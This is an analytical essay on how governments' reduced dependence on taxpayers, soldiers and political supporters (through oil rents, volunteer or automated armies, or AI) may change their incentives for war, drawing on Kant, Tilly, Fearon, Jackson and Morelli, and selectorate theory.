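# How reduced dependence on popular consent changes state incentives for war

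## What states need from their citizens

Governments need money, which most raise by taxing the people they rule. They also need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and enough political support, or at least acquiescence, to stay in power. How much a government needs from its people varies between countries and over time, and writers since the eighteenth century have connected this with war.

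A government that cannot survive without its people has to heed what they want. People who pay for a war, fight in it or lose relatives to it tend to resist wars that do them more harm than good, so a government that depends on them has a reason to avoid such wars. If it gets money or armed force elsewhere, that reason weakens, and it may go to war more readily.

Any of these steps can fail. Citizens sometimes want a war. A government that needs its people may still frighten them into silence. A ruler who can ignore the public may stay at peace for other reasons, such as the size of the enemy's army.

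### Money, service and support

A government's needs for revenue, force and political support do not have to rise and fall together. Taxes in the Gulf monarchies raise less than 5 percent of GDP, against about 25 percent in advanced economies, according to Daoud (2026), in *A Theory of Everything for the Middle East Political Economy*. The United Arab Emirates thus needs little of its citizens' money, but it has conscripted young men since 2014, so a family may well have a son in uniform while paying no income tax. The United States government depends on taxes and its leaders face elections, but it ended the draft in 1973 and fights with volunteers and, increasingly, uncrewed aircraft. A typical American family pays income tax but has nobody in uniform. The Emirates should be less restrained from war than the United States if taxes are what restrains governments, but more restrained if it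 is families' fear of losing their children.

Political support is harder for a government to do without than taxes. Iraq's government gets 90 percent of its income from oil, so its leaders can manage without taxing the public, but they still spend heavily to keep the public quiet. The government employs about 40 percent of the country's workforce, at roughly twice private-sector pay. Daoud regards these jobs as a clumsy way of handing out oil money. The winning coalition, meaning the people a leader must keep satisfied to stay in office, ranges from a few generals to half an electorate.

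Voters give or withhold consent every few years, but a state needs cooperation every day. People must pay their taxes without a collector at the door, clerks must process paperwork, and soldiers must obey orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit control, such as voting, from the implicit influence that people have because a state cannot run without them. An autocrat can escape elections, but even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse orders or let the regime fall. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit influence matters more, and they worry that AI could remove it while elections carry on. They base this on history and incentives, not on measurements. If they are right, a democracy could become much less dependent on its citizens without any change in its constitution, and an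 autocracy would lose its main domestic check.

### Kant on who bears the cost

Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) makes the classic case that requiring popular consent favours peace. Kant reasoned that citizens who must consent before a war can begin will be very cautious, because they would have to fight, pay for the war out of their own resources, repair the damage and carry the debt afterwards. A ruler who owns the state, he argued, can decide on war "as on a pleasure party" because he gives up nothing, not even his banquets or his hunting.

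Kant called the peaceful constitution republican, meaning a representative government in which the executive does not also make the laws. He distinguished this from democracy and thought that direct rule by everyone was a kind of despotism.

Kant's argument requires that citizens both bear the burdens of war and have a say in whether to fight. A conscript under an absolute king has no say, while a voter whose country fights with borrowed money and hired troops feels little of the burden. Kant knew governments could fight in these ways, and in the same essay he proposed forbidding states to hire out their troops to one another or borrow for war, and eventually abolishing standing armies. War credit worried him because it gave a government more money for war than any hoard of treasure, and it would run out only when taxes failed, which could take a long time. His objections were not all about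 citizens, since he opposed standing armies largely because they threaten neighboring states and because their upkeep can become so expensive that a short war looks like a relief.

Kant did not give a series of cases to show that republics fight less. He also said little about citizens who expect to profit from a war, or who hate the enemy enough to disregard what they might lose.

### How war created the dependence

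Kant assumed that rulers need their subjects' money and military service. Charles Tilly's *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (1985) traces that need to war. European lords who wanted to beat their rivals needed men, food and money, and they took them from the people under their control. To do so regularly, they built tax offices, courts and police forces. Where people resisted hard, rulers conceded guarantees of rights, representative assemblies and courts of appeal, which limited what rulers could do in later wars.

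States borrowed and taxed heavily to pay for war. French royal debt grew from 300 million francs in 1595 to about 3 billion in 1715, roughly eighteen years of royal revenue. British taxes rose from 15 to 24 percent of national income during the Napoleonic Wars. Taxes and debt seldom returned to prewar levels.

War therefore made governments dependent on their citizens, and that dependence may in turn have restrained war. This makes the restraint hard to test by comparing countries. A state that expects to fight will tax and conscript more, so it will look both very dependent on its people and prone to war, even if the dependence makes it less likely to fight. A small oil monarchy protected by a powerful ally may be peaceful for reasons unrelated to how it raises money.

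Tilly conceded that his essay contained "no evidence worthy of the name". It sketches a pattern drawn mostly from Western Europe, above all France. It contrasts European states with the many that gained independence in the twentieth century and got their weapons and training from abroad, often from the United States or the Soviet Union. The newer states' armies grew without the long bargaining that had bound European rulers to assemblies and creditors. Tilly was concerned that such armies can overshadow every other institution at home and seize power, but he did not claim that they start more wars.

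In the opinion essay *Algorithmic Giants, Ethical Infants* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), US Army strategist Bradley Craycraft argues that mass armies forced monarchs to trade political rights for military service. Autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision on each attack, could end that trade, he argues. Craycraft emphasizes the state's need for soldiers, whereas Tilly put much of the emphasis on its need for money. A government that replaces soldiers with machines still has to pay for the machines, and if the money comes from taxpayers, it still has to deal with them.

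### States that live on rent

Some governments also need little from taxpayers. In 1970 the economist Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran and its neighbors, called them rentier states. A rent here is income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, and few citizens are needed to earn it. *The State in Oil Rentier Economies* (Abdulla, 1999) explains that Mahdavy meant a state that depends mainly on rents from abroad that have very little to do with its society's productive effort.

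Hazem Beblawi's *The Rentier State in the Arab World* (1987) expanded this into a fuller definition. Rent must dominate the economy. It must come from abroad, because rent that one citizen pays another must first be earned at home. Only a few people may be involved in producing it, while the rest share it out and spend it, so a country that lives on tourism does not qualify if most of its people work for their living. The government must be the main recipient. The Arab oil states of the 1980s fitted this definition well, since oil supplied more than 90 percent of their budget revenue but employed no more than 2 to 3 percent of their workers.

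Beblawi concluded that people who pay virtually no taxes demand much less of a say in government. Giacomo Luciani, his co-editor on *The Rentier State* (1987), distinguished allocation states, which distribute income they receive from abroad, from production states, which rely on taxing the economy at home. Both studied how oil shapes a country's economy and domestic politics, so applying their ideas to war requires separate evidence.

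Oil is one source of such income. Daoud adds sovereign wealth fund returns, fees from trade routes such as the Suez Canal, land sales and foreign aid. The United States has promised Jordan $1.45 billion a year in budgetary and military support from 2023 through 2029, about 3 percent of Jordan's GDP. Such aid mostly shifts the government's dependence from its citizens to the donor, which may have firm views about whom the recipient should fight. If a government drew income from a few domestic AI firms, that income would fit Beblawi's definition less well, though earning it might also require few citizens.

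### Why war is a puzzle in the first place

War kills people and destroys property, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would both do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out the puzzle of why governments still go to war in the form that most later work has used. Lake and Wan's *Paradigm Shift* (2025) reports that widely used textbooks now present war as a failure of bargaining.

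In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth $30 on average to each player ($50 minus the $20 cost), so under any division that gives each more than $30, both players do better than they would by fighting.

Let *p* be the chance that state A wins a war against state B, and let *a* and *b* be the losses that fighting would cause A and B, as fractions of what is at stake. If neither side likes or dislikes risk for its own sake, war is worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. Both sides prefer a peaceful division whenever A's share lies between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. This range is *a* + *b* wide, so some bargain exists as long as fighting would cause either side any loss.

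Why, then, do wars happen? Fearon gave three answers that are consistent with rational leaders:

- **Private information.** Governments know their own strength and resolve better than their rivals do, and they gain by exaggerating both.
- **Commitment problems.** A rising power cannot bind itself to keep today's bargain once it is stronger, so a declining rival may prefer to fight now.
- **Indivisible stakes.** Two princes cannot easily share a throne. Fearon found this the least convincing answer, since states can usually pay each other or bring in other issues; the United States bought Louisiana and Alaska.

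Jackson and Morelli (2009) show in *The Reasons for Wars* how private information can prevent a bargain. Suppose a country is equally likely to be strong, with a three-in-four chance of winning a war, or weak, with a one-in-four chance, and its rival cannot tell which. A deal that is certain to keep the peace must be acceptable to a strong country, so it has to offer three quarters of the prize minus the cost of war. A weak country can get the same terms by pretending to be strong. The rival is left with a quarter of the prize plus the cost of war, although it would win a war half the time. If war costs each side less than an eighth of the prize, the rival is better off fighting than accepting.

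In this theory, a state's dependence on its citizens matters because it affects what war costs its leaders. Suppose the leaders on one side of Fearon's example stop feeling most of the cost of war, so that it falls for them from $20 to $5. War is now worth $45 to them, up from $30. In this model, that change does not by itself cause war, because both sides still prefer any division that gives those leaders between $45 and $70 to war. But the other side must now concede at least $45 to keep the peace, instead of $30. The range of acceptable divisions has also shrunk from $40 to $25, which leaves less room for error when one side bluffs.

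Fearon treated each state as a single actor. He deliberately left out leaders who enjoy the gains of war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, even though he believed such cases were very important in practice. Jackson and Morelli restored these cases as a separate cause of bargaining failure. Their *Political Bias and War* measures them by political bias, which is the decision-maker's share of a war's gains divided by their share of its losses.

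### What researchers count

Tests of these ideas depend on what counts as conflict. Many studies use the lists of the Correlates of War project, which catalogs conflicts between states since 1816. To be listed as a war, a conflict must cause at least 1,000 battle deaths within a year. A militarized interstate dispute requires only that one state threaten, display or use force against another, and most disputes stop well short of war. Researchers usually examine pairs of states year by year to find what makes conflict more likely. War occurs in only about one in 14,000 pairs in a given year. Lake and Wan point out that this rarity became clear only when analysts included the pairs that could have fought but did not.

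There have been so few wars that a handful of cases can change a result. There are enough disputes to make finer comparisons, but they include incidents as small as the seizure of a fishing boat, which may be weak evidence of whether a government would accept thousands of deaths.

Some studies count initiations, cases in which a state moved first. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, both countries depended on oil revenue and both were at war, but only Iraq had chosen to attack. A study that counted participation would treat them alike. Initiation is the closest measure for a theory about what restrains governments, although coders often have to judge who began a quarrel that had been building for months.

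The measures can also diverge. In *Blood and robots*, Gartzke (2019) expects that replacing soldiers with machines will make conflict more frequent but less decisive, which could raise the number of disputes without changing the number of wars. A government that has become more willing to fight may also get its way without fighting. In the altered version of Fearon's example, the side with the lower cost of war can hold out for at least $45. A count of wars would not show that change, and a count of disputes would show it only if the government made its threat openly.

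## How a leader's share of costs and gains affects the choice of war

A general may gain power from a war, or a president may win re-election, while other people pay for most of it and make up most of the dead. Economists use the term moral hazard for taking more risk because someone else would suffer the losses. Jackson and Morelli worked out when a leader's moral hazard is enough to cause a war, even if both governments know each other's exact strength and can pay each other to keep the peace.

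### The leader's calculation

The model has two countries, *i* and *j*. From the viewpoint of *j*'s leader, the choice depends on these quantities:

- *w(i)* and *w(j)* are the wealth of the two countries.
- *p* is the chance that *j* wins a war.
- *C* is the fraction of its own wealth that each country loses by fighting, whether it wins or not.
- *G* is the fraction of the loser's wealth that the winner takes.
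- *B* is the political bias of *j*'s leader.

A leader who owns 10 percent of the country's wealth but would keep 20 percent of anything won in a war has a bias of 2. Jackson and Morelli also treat glory, power and a better chance of re-election as extra spoils. Bias can be less than 1, for example if a leader expects to lose office after a defeat and so fears losses more than the country does.

If *j* fights, it has a chance *p* of taking *G·w(i)*. It loses *C·w(j)* for certain, and a further *G·w(j)* if it is defeated. The leader gives the gains *B* times their normal weight, and so wants war when

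*B · p · G · w(i)* > [*C* + (1 − *p*) *· G*] *· w(j)*

Suppose the countries each have wealth of 1 and are equally likely to win. Fighting costs 0.10, and the winner takes 0.30 from the loser. On average, *j* gains 0.15 from its chance of victory and loses 0.25, of which 0.10 is the cost of fighting and 0.15 comes from its chance of defeat. An unbiased leader would not attack, but a leader with a bias of 2 would, because that leader counts the gain as 0.30. A leader would attack if the bias were greater than 0.25 divided by 0.15, or about 1.67.

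Biased leaders also accept worse odds. In this example, an unbiased leader wants war only if the chance of winning is better than two in three. A 45 percent chance is enough for a leader with a bias of 2, and a 27 percent chance is enough for one with a bias of 4. Jackson and Morelli suggest that this may help explain why democracies tend to win their wars against autocracies, if democratic leaders are less biased and avoid wars with poor odds. It may also explain why weak countries sometimes attack strong ones.

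When angry taxpayers or bereaved families can no longer remove a leader, the leader bears a smaller share of a war's losses. If the leader's share of the gains stays the same, the leader's bias toward war rises.

But the bias depends only on the ratio of the leader's share of the spoils to their share of the country's wealth, and a leader who stops needing the public may also come to own more of that wealth. If the leader in the example above came to own 20 percent of the country's wealth and still kept 20 percent of the spoils, the bias would return to 1. Jackson and Morelli use this effect to help explain why conquerors eventually stop, since each victory leaves them with more to lose. A ruler who personally owns the oil fields has good reason to fear an invasion but may care much less about dead soldiers. The model cannot capture that difference because it counts all the costs of war as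 lost wealth and gives the leader one share of the total.

### Paying for peace

A leader who wants war may accept money, territory or some other concession instead. In the example, suppose *j*'s leader has a bias of 2 and *i*'s leader is unbiased. *j*'s leader would settle for as little as 0.025 of *i*'s wealth. *i*'s leader expects to lose 0.10 from a war and would give up to that much to avoid one. Any concession between 0.025 and 0.10 keeps the peace.

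If both leaders have a bias of 2, both want war, and neither will pay the other to prevent it. The table shows how the outcome changes with bias and the cost of fighting. In every row, the countries are equally rich and equally likely to win, and the winner takes 0.30.

| Cost of fighting (*C*) | Bias of *j*'s leader | Bias of *i*'s leader | Least that *j* accepts | Most that *i* pays | Outcome |
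|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 1 | nothing | no payment needed | peace |
| 0.10 | 2 | 1 | 0.025 | 0.10 | peace, with a payment |
| 0.10 | 2 | 2 | 0.025 | nothing | war |
| 0.10 | 6 | 1 | 0.108 | 0.10 | war |
| 0.04 | 1 | 1 | nothing | no payment needed | peace |
| 0.04 | 2 | 1 | 0.055 | 0.04 | war |

Lowering the cost of war, *C*, is a different danger from reducing a leader's exposure to that cost. A lower *C* does not cause war between two unbiased leaders, who can always find a bargain that both prefer to fighting, as in Fearon's example. Jackson and Morelli call this "unbiased peace" and offer it as an explanation of why democracies rarely fight each other, assuming that democratic leaders are usually less biased. Two democracies with biased leaders could still go to war.

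The cost of fighting matters a great deal once a leader is biased. When *C* falls from 0.10 to 0.04, *j*'s leader demands more because war is more attractive, and *i*'s leader offers less because war is less frightening. An unbiased neighbor can buy off a leader with a bias of up to 5 at the higher cost, but only up to about 1.7 at the lower cost.

Replacing soldiers with machines would lower the cost of fighting, but perhaps for only one side. The model uses the same *C* for both. If the cost falls to 0.04 only for *j*, the country with the biased leader, that leader still demands 0.055, but *i* still faces a cost of 0.10 and will pay up to that amount. The two can still strike a bargain, but *j* can extort more from *i* than it could before its cost fell. In this example, they fight only if the cost falls to 0.04 for both.

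### Treaties and hawks

The example so far assumes that a leader who takes a payment keeps the promise not to attack. An international organization might enforce the promise, or the leader might want a reputation for honoring deals. Without either, the payment has to be large enough that *j*'s leader no longer wants war after receiving it.

That raises the smallest payment that can keep the peace. With *C* at 0.10 and a bias of 2 on one side, it rises from 0.025 to about 0.063, even if the payment has no effect on who would win a war. If it does have an effect, there may be no payment that prevents war. For example, if *i* paid 0.10, the most it is willing to give, and this raised *j*'s chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent, the leader of *j* would take the money and attack.

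A larger payment to a rival can lead to war when a smaller one would have prevented it. In an example from Jackson and Morelli, transferring 10 percent of a country's wealth raises the recipient's chance of victory from one in two to three in four, and war follows. A transfer of 8 percent would have barely changed the odds and kept the peace.

A drawback of enforceable treaties is that they give citizens a reason to want a biased leader. If countries could not pay each other, citizens would do best with a leader who weighs war as they do. But when payments are possible, a leader known to be eager for war can extract them from other countries.

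Suppose the winner takes 0.40, fighting costs 0.10, and the citizens of each country can choose a leader with a bias of either 1 or 3. If both countries choose 1, there is peace and neither pays the other. If only one country chooses 3, it collects 0.10 from the other without a fight. If both choose 3, they go to war, and each loses 0.10 on average. Jackson and Morelli expect one country to choose a leader with a bias of 3 and the other to pay.

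Choosing a hawk is riskier when citizens do not know in advance how much a war would be worth. If the winner's share turns out to be 0.60, the same leader demands about 0.17 but the other country still offers only 0.10, so they fight. Even a government that depends completely on its people could have a biased leader, because the people might want one to bargain for them.

### Buying off hawks at home

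A country might also avoid war by compensating its own hawks. Davis (2021), in *War as a Redistributive Problem*, argues that a group's political influence has less effect on whether a country goes to war when the government can cheaply move money between groups. In Davis's model, the gains from war go first to one group, such as military contractors, and the gains from a peaceful bargain go first to another. The government then taxes one group to pay the other.

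If these transfers cost nothing, the government always chooses peace, even if it cares about the hawks a hundred times as much as about everyone else. Peace leaves more to share out, so the government can make the hawks better off than war would. War becomes possible when some of the money is lost in the transfer. Taxes are costly to collect and discourage work, and voters may object to paying arms makers for a war that never happened.

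For example, suppose victory is worth 100 to a country, defeat is worth 60, the odds are even, fighting costs 10, and a peaceful bargain is worth 90. The government cares twice as much about the hawks as about everyone else. In Davis's formula, it then prefers war only if less than about 41 percent of what it takes from one group reaches the other. War becomes less likely when the people who gain from peace are easier to tax. If the government can more easily tax those who gain from war, it can share the spoils more widely, which makes war more likely.

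A ruler who can hand out oil money at will might find it easier to pay off an ambitious general than a ruler who must first collect taxes, which complicates the idea that governments with their own income are more dangerous. The money would not help if the general wanted glory, or if the ruler was the one who wanted the war. Jackson and Morelli's main model excludes payments from a country to its own leader, though they acknowledge that such payments are possible in principle.

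### Legislators with sons of draft age

To test whether personal stakes influence decisions about war, researchers need to compare leaders whose stakes differ for reasons unrelated to their politics. McGuirk, Hilger and Miller (2023), in *No Kin in the Game*, looked for such differences in the families of members of the US Congress. They studied votes on conscription from 1917 to 1974, a period that includes both world wars, Korea and Vietnam. They worked out the ages and sexes of the legislators' children from census records, obituaries and biographies.

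Of the 2,287 legislators in the full sample, the main comparison uses the 1,427 who had at least one child of draft age, or within four years of reaching it, at the time of a vote. A child's sex is a matter of chance, so legislators with sons and those with daughters should otherwise have voted alike. Having a son of draft age reduced support for conscription by 7 to 11 percentage points, from an average of 58 percent. For comparison, legislators were about 11 points more likely to support the draft when the president came from their own party.

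McGuirk and colleagues also compared legislators whose only son was just below the upper age limit for the draft with those whose only son was just above it. Support for conscription was almost 19 points higher among those whose sons were too old. They found no such jump for daughters. When they followed the same legislators over time, support rose by about 12 points in the year after a youngest son passed the age limit. This suggests that legislators were responding to the risk to their sons and had not just learned how terrible war is, since that lesson should have kept them opposed after their sons were safe.

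Most of the gap came from legislators whose children were still slightly too young for the draft. The result is weaker for those whose children were already old enough. In that group, legislators with sons were only 2 to 5 points less supportive than those with daughters, a difference small enough to be due to chance. McGuirk and colleagues think this is because daughters of that age often had husbands who could be drafted, so their parents also had something to fear. That is plausible, but they had no data on sons-in-law and could not check it directly. The jump at the upper age limit does not depend on comparing sons with daughters.

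The risk to any one son was fairly small. McGuirk and colleagues estimate that a man registered for the draft had about a 0.2 percent chance of dying in battle, although many more came home injured or traumatized. Sons of powerful families could also often avoid serving.

Some legislators at the time saw the moral hazard. In 1917, Hubert Stephens of Mississippi proposed making members of Congress subject to the draft. Frank Clark of Florida supported him, saying it would be cowardly to declare war and send young boys to fight "while our precious hides are exempt." The House voted the amendment down, 130 to 86.

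### From the draft to war itself

A legislator with a son of draft age might oppose conscription but be happy for the country to fight a war with volunteers. In 1970, senators voted on the Hatfield-Goldwater amendment, which would have raised military pay to attract enough volunteers to end the draft. A senator who thought the Vietnam War was right could have supported the amendment to keep a son out of the army. Labor unions opposed conscription partly because they thought it exploited workers, since the alternative was to pay soldiers more.

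People who opposed the draft often opposed war too. Isolationists and pacifists opposed conscription because they did not want the country to fight abroad. President Nixon, who had campaigned for a volunteer army, opposed the Hatfield-Goldwater amendment in part because he thought the draft was essential while the United States kept a large force in Southeast Asia. If a government cannot fight without conscripts, a legislator who votes against the draft is also voting against the war, whatever the motive.

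Most of the votes concerned wars that had already begun. President Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking Congress to declare war, so legislators voted on drafting men for a war they had not voted to start. The study is therefore better evidence about how large a war becomes and how long it lasts than about whether it begins.

A few votes bore more directly on the choice between war and peace. The pro-conscription side won 88 of the 103 votes in the main analysis, and McGuirk and colleagues estimate that 30 of the 88 would have gone the other way if every legislator had had a son of draft age. The 30 include the Hatfield-Goldwater amendment and a failed attempt in 1971 to withdraw from Southeast Asia entirely. The estimate assumes that nothing else would have changed, but party leaders might well have written different bills if every legislator had had a son at risk.

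McGuirk and colleagues also checked votes unrelated to the draft. On those votes, legislators with draft-age sons were no less likely to side with the best-known hawks in Congress. This suggests that having sons did not change legislators' politics in general. It is weak evidence about their attitude to war, because these votes covered all the other business of Congress.

It is also unclear which legislators better represented the public. In Jackson and Morelli's terms, a legislator with no son at risk may bear too small a share of a war's costs, and one with a son at the front too large a share. During the First World War, when conscription seems to have been popular, legislators with sons of draft age were less likely to win re-election. That disadvantage had disappeared by the Cold War, when the draft had become unpopular. A leader with a large personal stake may therefore resist a war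 that most citizens want.

*Out of the Service, Into the House* reports that during the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, members of the House of Representatives with military experience were more likely to vote for greater oversight of the wars and for limits on deploying troops. These veterans were unlikely to be sent back to fight, so their votes probably owe more to what they knew about war than to what they personally stood to lose.

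European monarchs provide evidence about war itself, and they usually had more control over the decision to fight than a member of Congress has. Benzell and Cooke (2021), in *A Network of Thrones*, studied royal families from 1495 to 1918. When a relative shared by two rulers died for reasons unrelated to politics, the family tie between them weakened, and wars became substantially more frequent and longer. One explanation is that a ruler loses more by fighting a close relative than by fighting a stranger. But according to an article from the American Economic Association, royal relatives also carried messages between courts, encouraged trade and served as hostages. Losing a relative could therefore make war more likely by making negotiation harder, without changing what the ruler stood to lose.

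These studies all deal with the costs of war to decision-makers, but bias also depends on who gets the gains. Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch (2018), in *Spoils division rules shape aggression between natural groups*, tested this in a contest game with members of three Ethiopian societies, some of which were on violent terms with each other. When the rules gave some members of the winning side a larger share of the prize, those members played aggressively and those who would get less played defensively, whether or not their societies were enemies in real life. When the winners shared the prize equally, players put more into the contest if their societies were hostile to each other. Players could not order others to fight and did not risk being killed.

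## How many supporters a leader needs, and what that does to war

In Jackson and Morelli's model, one leader decides whether to go to war based on what that leader stands to gain or lose. But generals, party officials or voters can usually remove a leader who disappoints them, so the leader also has to consider what a war would do for those people. Selectorate theory, which four political scientists developed in the 1990s, predicts what leaders will do from how many such people there are.

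### The selectorate and the winning coalition

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the sizes of two groups. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition, *W*, is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support can keep the leader in office. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate. In a one-party state, the selectorate might be the party's members, and the winning coalition a few powerful people among them.

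A winning coalition can be smaller than a majority even in a democracy. A British prime minister needs about half the seats in Parliament, and a candidate in a two-party race needs about half the votes to win a seat, so a prime minister can take office with the support of about a quarter of voters. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an overview of the theory on the forum LessWrong, points out that the early data did not separate such systems from other democracies.

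Leaders can spend money on public goods, such as courts and national defense, which benefit everyone, or on private goods, such as bribes and monopolies, which only their supporters receive. They keep whatever they do not spend. Suppose a leader has $1,000, which could buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. A leader who needs 10 supporters can give them $100 each instead, and they will prefer the cash. A leader who needs 100 supporters can give them only $10 each, so they will prefer the public good. In this example, public goods become the leader's better choice once he or she needs more than 50 supporters.

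Much real spending does both. An army protects everyone, but an overpriced arms contract for a minister's friend is also a private reward.

The size of the selectorate matters because it affects loyalty. A challenger can promise to reward the leader's supporters for defecting, but may drop them for others once in power. In the model, a defector's chance of a lasting place in the new coalition is *W/S*. If a leader needs 10 supporters from a selectorate of 1,000, that chance is 1 in 100, and deserting is very risky. If the leader needs 500, the chance is 1 in 2. Supporters with poor prospects elsewhere will stay loyal for less, which leaves the leader more money to keep or to spend on other things.

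*W* measures only a government's need for political support, not its need for taxes or soldiers.

### Sharing the spoils of a war

Suppose winning a war brings spoils worth 100, which the leader divides equally among the supporters, and losing costs each supporter 1. Ten supporters would get 10 each, while 10,000 would get 0.01 each. The ten would gain on average from any war with more than a 9 percent chance of victory, but the 10,000 would need more than a 99 percent chance.

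Victory may also bring a benefit that everyone shares, such as a safer border. The last column of the table adds a public benefit worth 1 to each person.

| Supporters | Spoils for each | Odds they need, spoils only | Odds they need, with a public benefit of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9% | 8% |
| 100 | 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 99% | 50% |

The public benefit hardly matters to the ten, but it is almost the only reason the 10,000 have to fight. A large coalition may therefore support a war for security, or for a cause it believes in, even if plunder would not cover the cost.

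The ten supporters have what Jackson and Morelli call political bias, since they would receive all the spoils but bear only a small part of the country's losses. The example assumes that defeat hurts each of them no more than it would hurt an ordinary voter, though close associates of a ruler may have much more to lose.

### Trying harder and choosing more carefully

Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999), in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, applied this reasoning to war. In their model, leaders decide whether to fight or negotiate. If they fight, they choose how to split their resources between the war and their supporters, who then decide whether to keep the leader.

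The model predicts that leaders with large coalitions will try harder to win. A simplified version shows why. Suppose a leader has a reserve of money, *R*, that would turn defeat into victory if the leader spent it on the war. The leader could instead divide it among the *W* supporters. If victory is worth *v* to each supporter, they want the leader to spend the money on the war when

*v* > *R / W*

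If the reserve is 100 and victory is worth 1 to each person, ten supporters would each give up 10 to gain 1, so they would rather lose the war and keep the money. Ten thousand supporters would each give up only 0.01, so they would want the leader to spend the reserve on winning.

The model also predicts that leaders with large coalitions start only wars they expect to win, because they cannot hand out enough private rewards to make up for a defeat and so are more likely to lose office after one. A leader with a small coalition can lose a war and keep rewarding the supporters he needs. Valenzuela Correa and Smith (2025), in *Political Life Cycles and Dispute Onset*, contrast Anthony Eden, who resigned as British prime minister after the Suez Crisis of 1956, with Saddam Hussein. US-led forces drove Hussein's army out of Kuwait in 1991, but his core supporters stayed loyal and put down the uprisings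 that followed.

This makes large-coalition leaders selective about which wars they fight, but not necessarily peaceful. A powerful democracy may be quite willing to attack a weak country that it expects to defeat, and colonial conquest fits this prediction. According to *Chapter 6 Selectorate theory (Week 8)*, a set of course notes, Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors argued that theories based on democratic norms cannot explain such conquests, or covert operations by one democracy against another.

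The model also explains why two democracies would rarely fight. Each would try hard to win, so both are dangerous to attack. If each will fight only when it thinks it will probably win, they cannot both want war unless at least one misjudges its chances. The weaker one has reason to give way, which avoids war but could still let a strong democracy bully a weak one.

If a government's winning coalition shrank from 10,000 people to ten, the theory predicts it would become more willing to fight at poor odds and would put less effort into winning. It would not necessarily start more wars against weak neighbors, since the larger coalition might have supported those too.

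### What the democratic peace can prove

The best-known evidence that political institutions affect war is the democratic peace. Democracies almost never fight each other but are about as prone to conflict overall as other states, according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Applications*, a 2023 lecture on regime type and war. If voters' dislike of the burdens of war were enough to keep a country at peace, democracies should also fight fewer wars against autocracies. The pattern therefore fits selectorate theory better than it fits a simple reading of Kant.

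But the theory's developers built it with that pattern in mind, so the pattern is not a strong test of it. Other explanations also fit. Democratic governments may be better at showing how determined they are, which would reduce the bluffing that, in Fearon's account, can lead to war. They may also trade more with each other or share norms about settling quarrels. During the Cold War, many democracies were allies against the Soviet Union, which gave them little reason to fight one another.

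Survey experiments by Jessica Weeks and Michael Tomz, which MIT OpenCourseWare summarizes, suggest that voters care about more than their own losses. Weeks and Tomz asked people in the United States and the United Kingdom about military strikes on other countries. Support was substantially lower when the target was a democracy than when it was an otherwise identical autocracy, mainly because people saw democracies as less threatening and thought it less moral to attack them. Expectations about cost or failure mattered less.

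If that is right, reducing what citizens lose in a war would not remove all their objections to it. But a government that no longer needed their support could ignore all their objections, including the moral ones. People may also respond differently in a real crisis, after weeks of speeches about the enemy, than in a survey about an imaginary one.

### Testing the theory's other predictions

A better test uses predictions that the theory's developers did not already know to be true. In 2004 the same four researchers tested five such predictions on data for up to about 140 states between 1816 and 1993. They started from two pieces of military advice. Sun Tzu, writing for a monarch some 2,500 years ago, advised against raising a second levy of troops if the first proved too small. Caspar Weinberger, the US secretary of defense, argued in 1984 that his country should commit forces only if it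 fully intended to win. The researchers thought each man had given good advice for the kind of leader he served.

The results on odds of victory supported the theory. Leaders with large coalitions were more reluctant than others to fight wars unless their odds were overwhelming. They were also selective about disputes short of war, but less so, which makes sense if a failed threat harms a leader less than a lost war. The willingness of leaders with small coalitions to enter a dispute or a war did not depend on their odds of winning. The results were similar whether the researchers measured the odds on a continuous scale or set a threshold.

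That last finding is surprising, because even a ruler who can survive defeat should usually prefer to win. Measurement error may explain part of it. Researchers have to estimate the odds of victory from outside, while a ruler knows things about the army or an ally's promises that aren't in any data set. If autocracies are more secretive, estimates of their odds may be less accurate, and a real preference for winnable wars would be harder to detect.

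The predictions about effort also held up. When a war did not end quickly, democracies increased their effort more than autocracies did, and they demobilized much more slowly afterward. As soon as the fighting stops, an autocrat can go back to spending war money on rewards for supporters, while a democratic leader gains more from protecting whatever the war achieved for the public.

However, extra effort may not be the main reason democracies tend to win. In wars from 1816 to 2000, democracies fought alongside more allies than other states did, and this accounts for most of their advantage. Perhaps democracies find partners more easily because their war aims are easier to share. Removing a common threat benefits every ally, whereas plunder has to be divided among them.

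### Is it the coalition or democracy in general?

Countries with large winning coalitions also tend to have free newspapers, independent courts and limits on executive power, any of which might affect war. Researchers therefore have to separate the effect of coalition size from the effects of other features of democracy. This is hard because the original measure of coalition size (*W*) drew on some of the same ratings that political scientists use to score democracy.

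The theory's developers had tried to solve this problem in their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. They removed from each country's democracy score the part that *W* and *S* could predict, and used the remainder as a control. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone objected in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008) that this does not really control for democracy. The method attributes to *W* any effect that could come from either *W* or democracy, even if the actual cause is a free press.

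In a reply the same year, the developers accepted the criticism of their method and ran new tests, with separate controls for the parts of democracy that *W* leaves out. *W* had a statistically significant effect in the predicted direction on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. This supports the claim that coalition size affects how governments spend money. It is weaker evidence on whether coalition size affects war, a question outside their dispute with Clarke and Stone. Two of the four have since published a finer measure of coalition size, which should help to separate it from democracy, but it cannot help much where the two nearly always go together.

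Ryan Kennedy's *Survival and Accountability* (2009) questions the evidence linking coalition size to how long leaders stay in office. This matters for the war model because, if leaders with small coalitions are not safer in office, they have more reason to worry about defeat than the model assumes.

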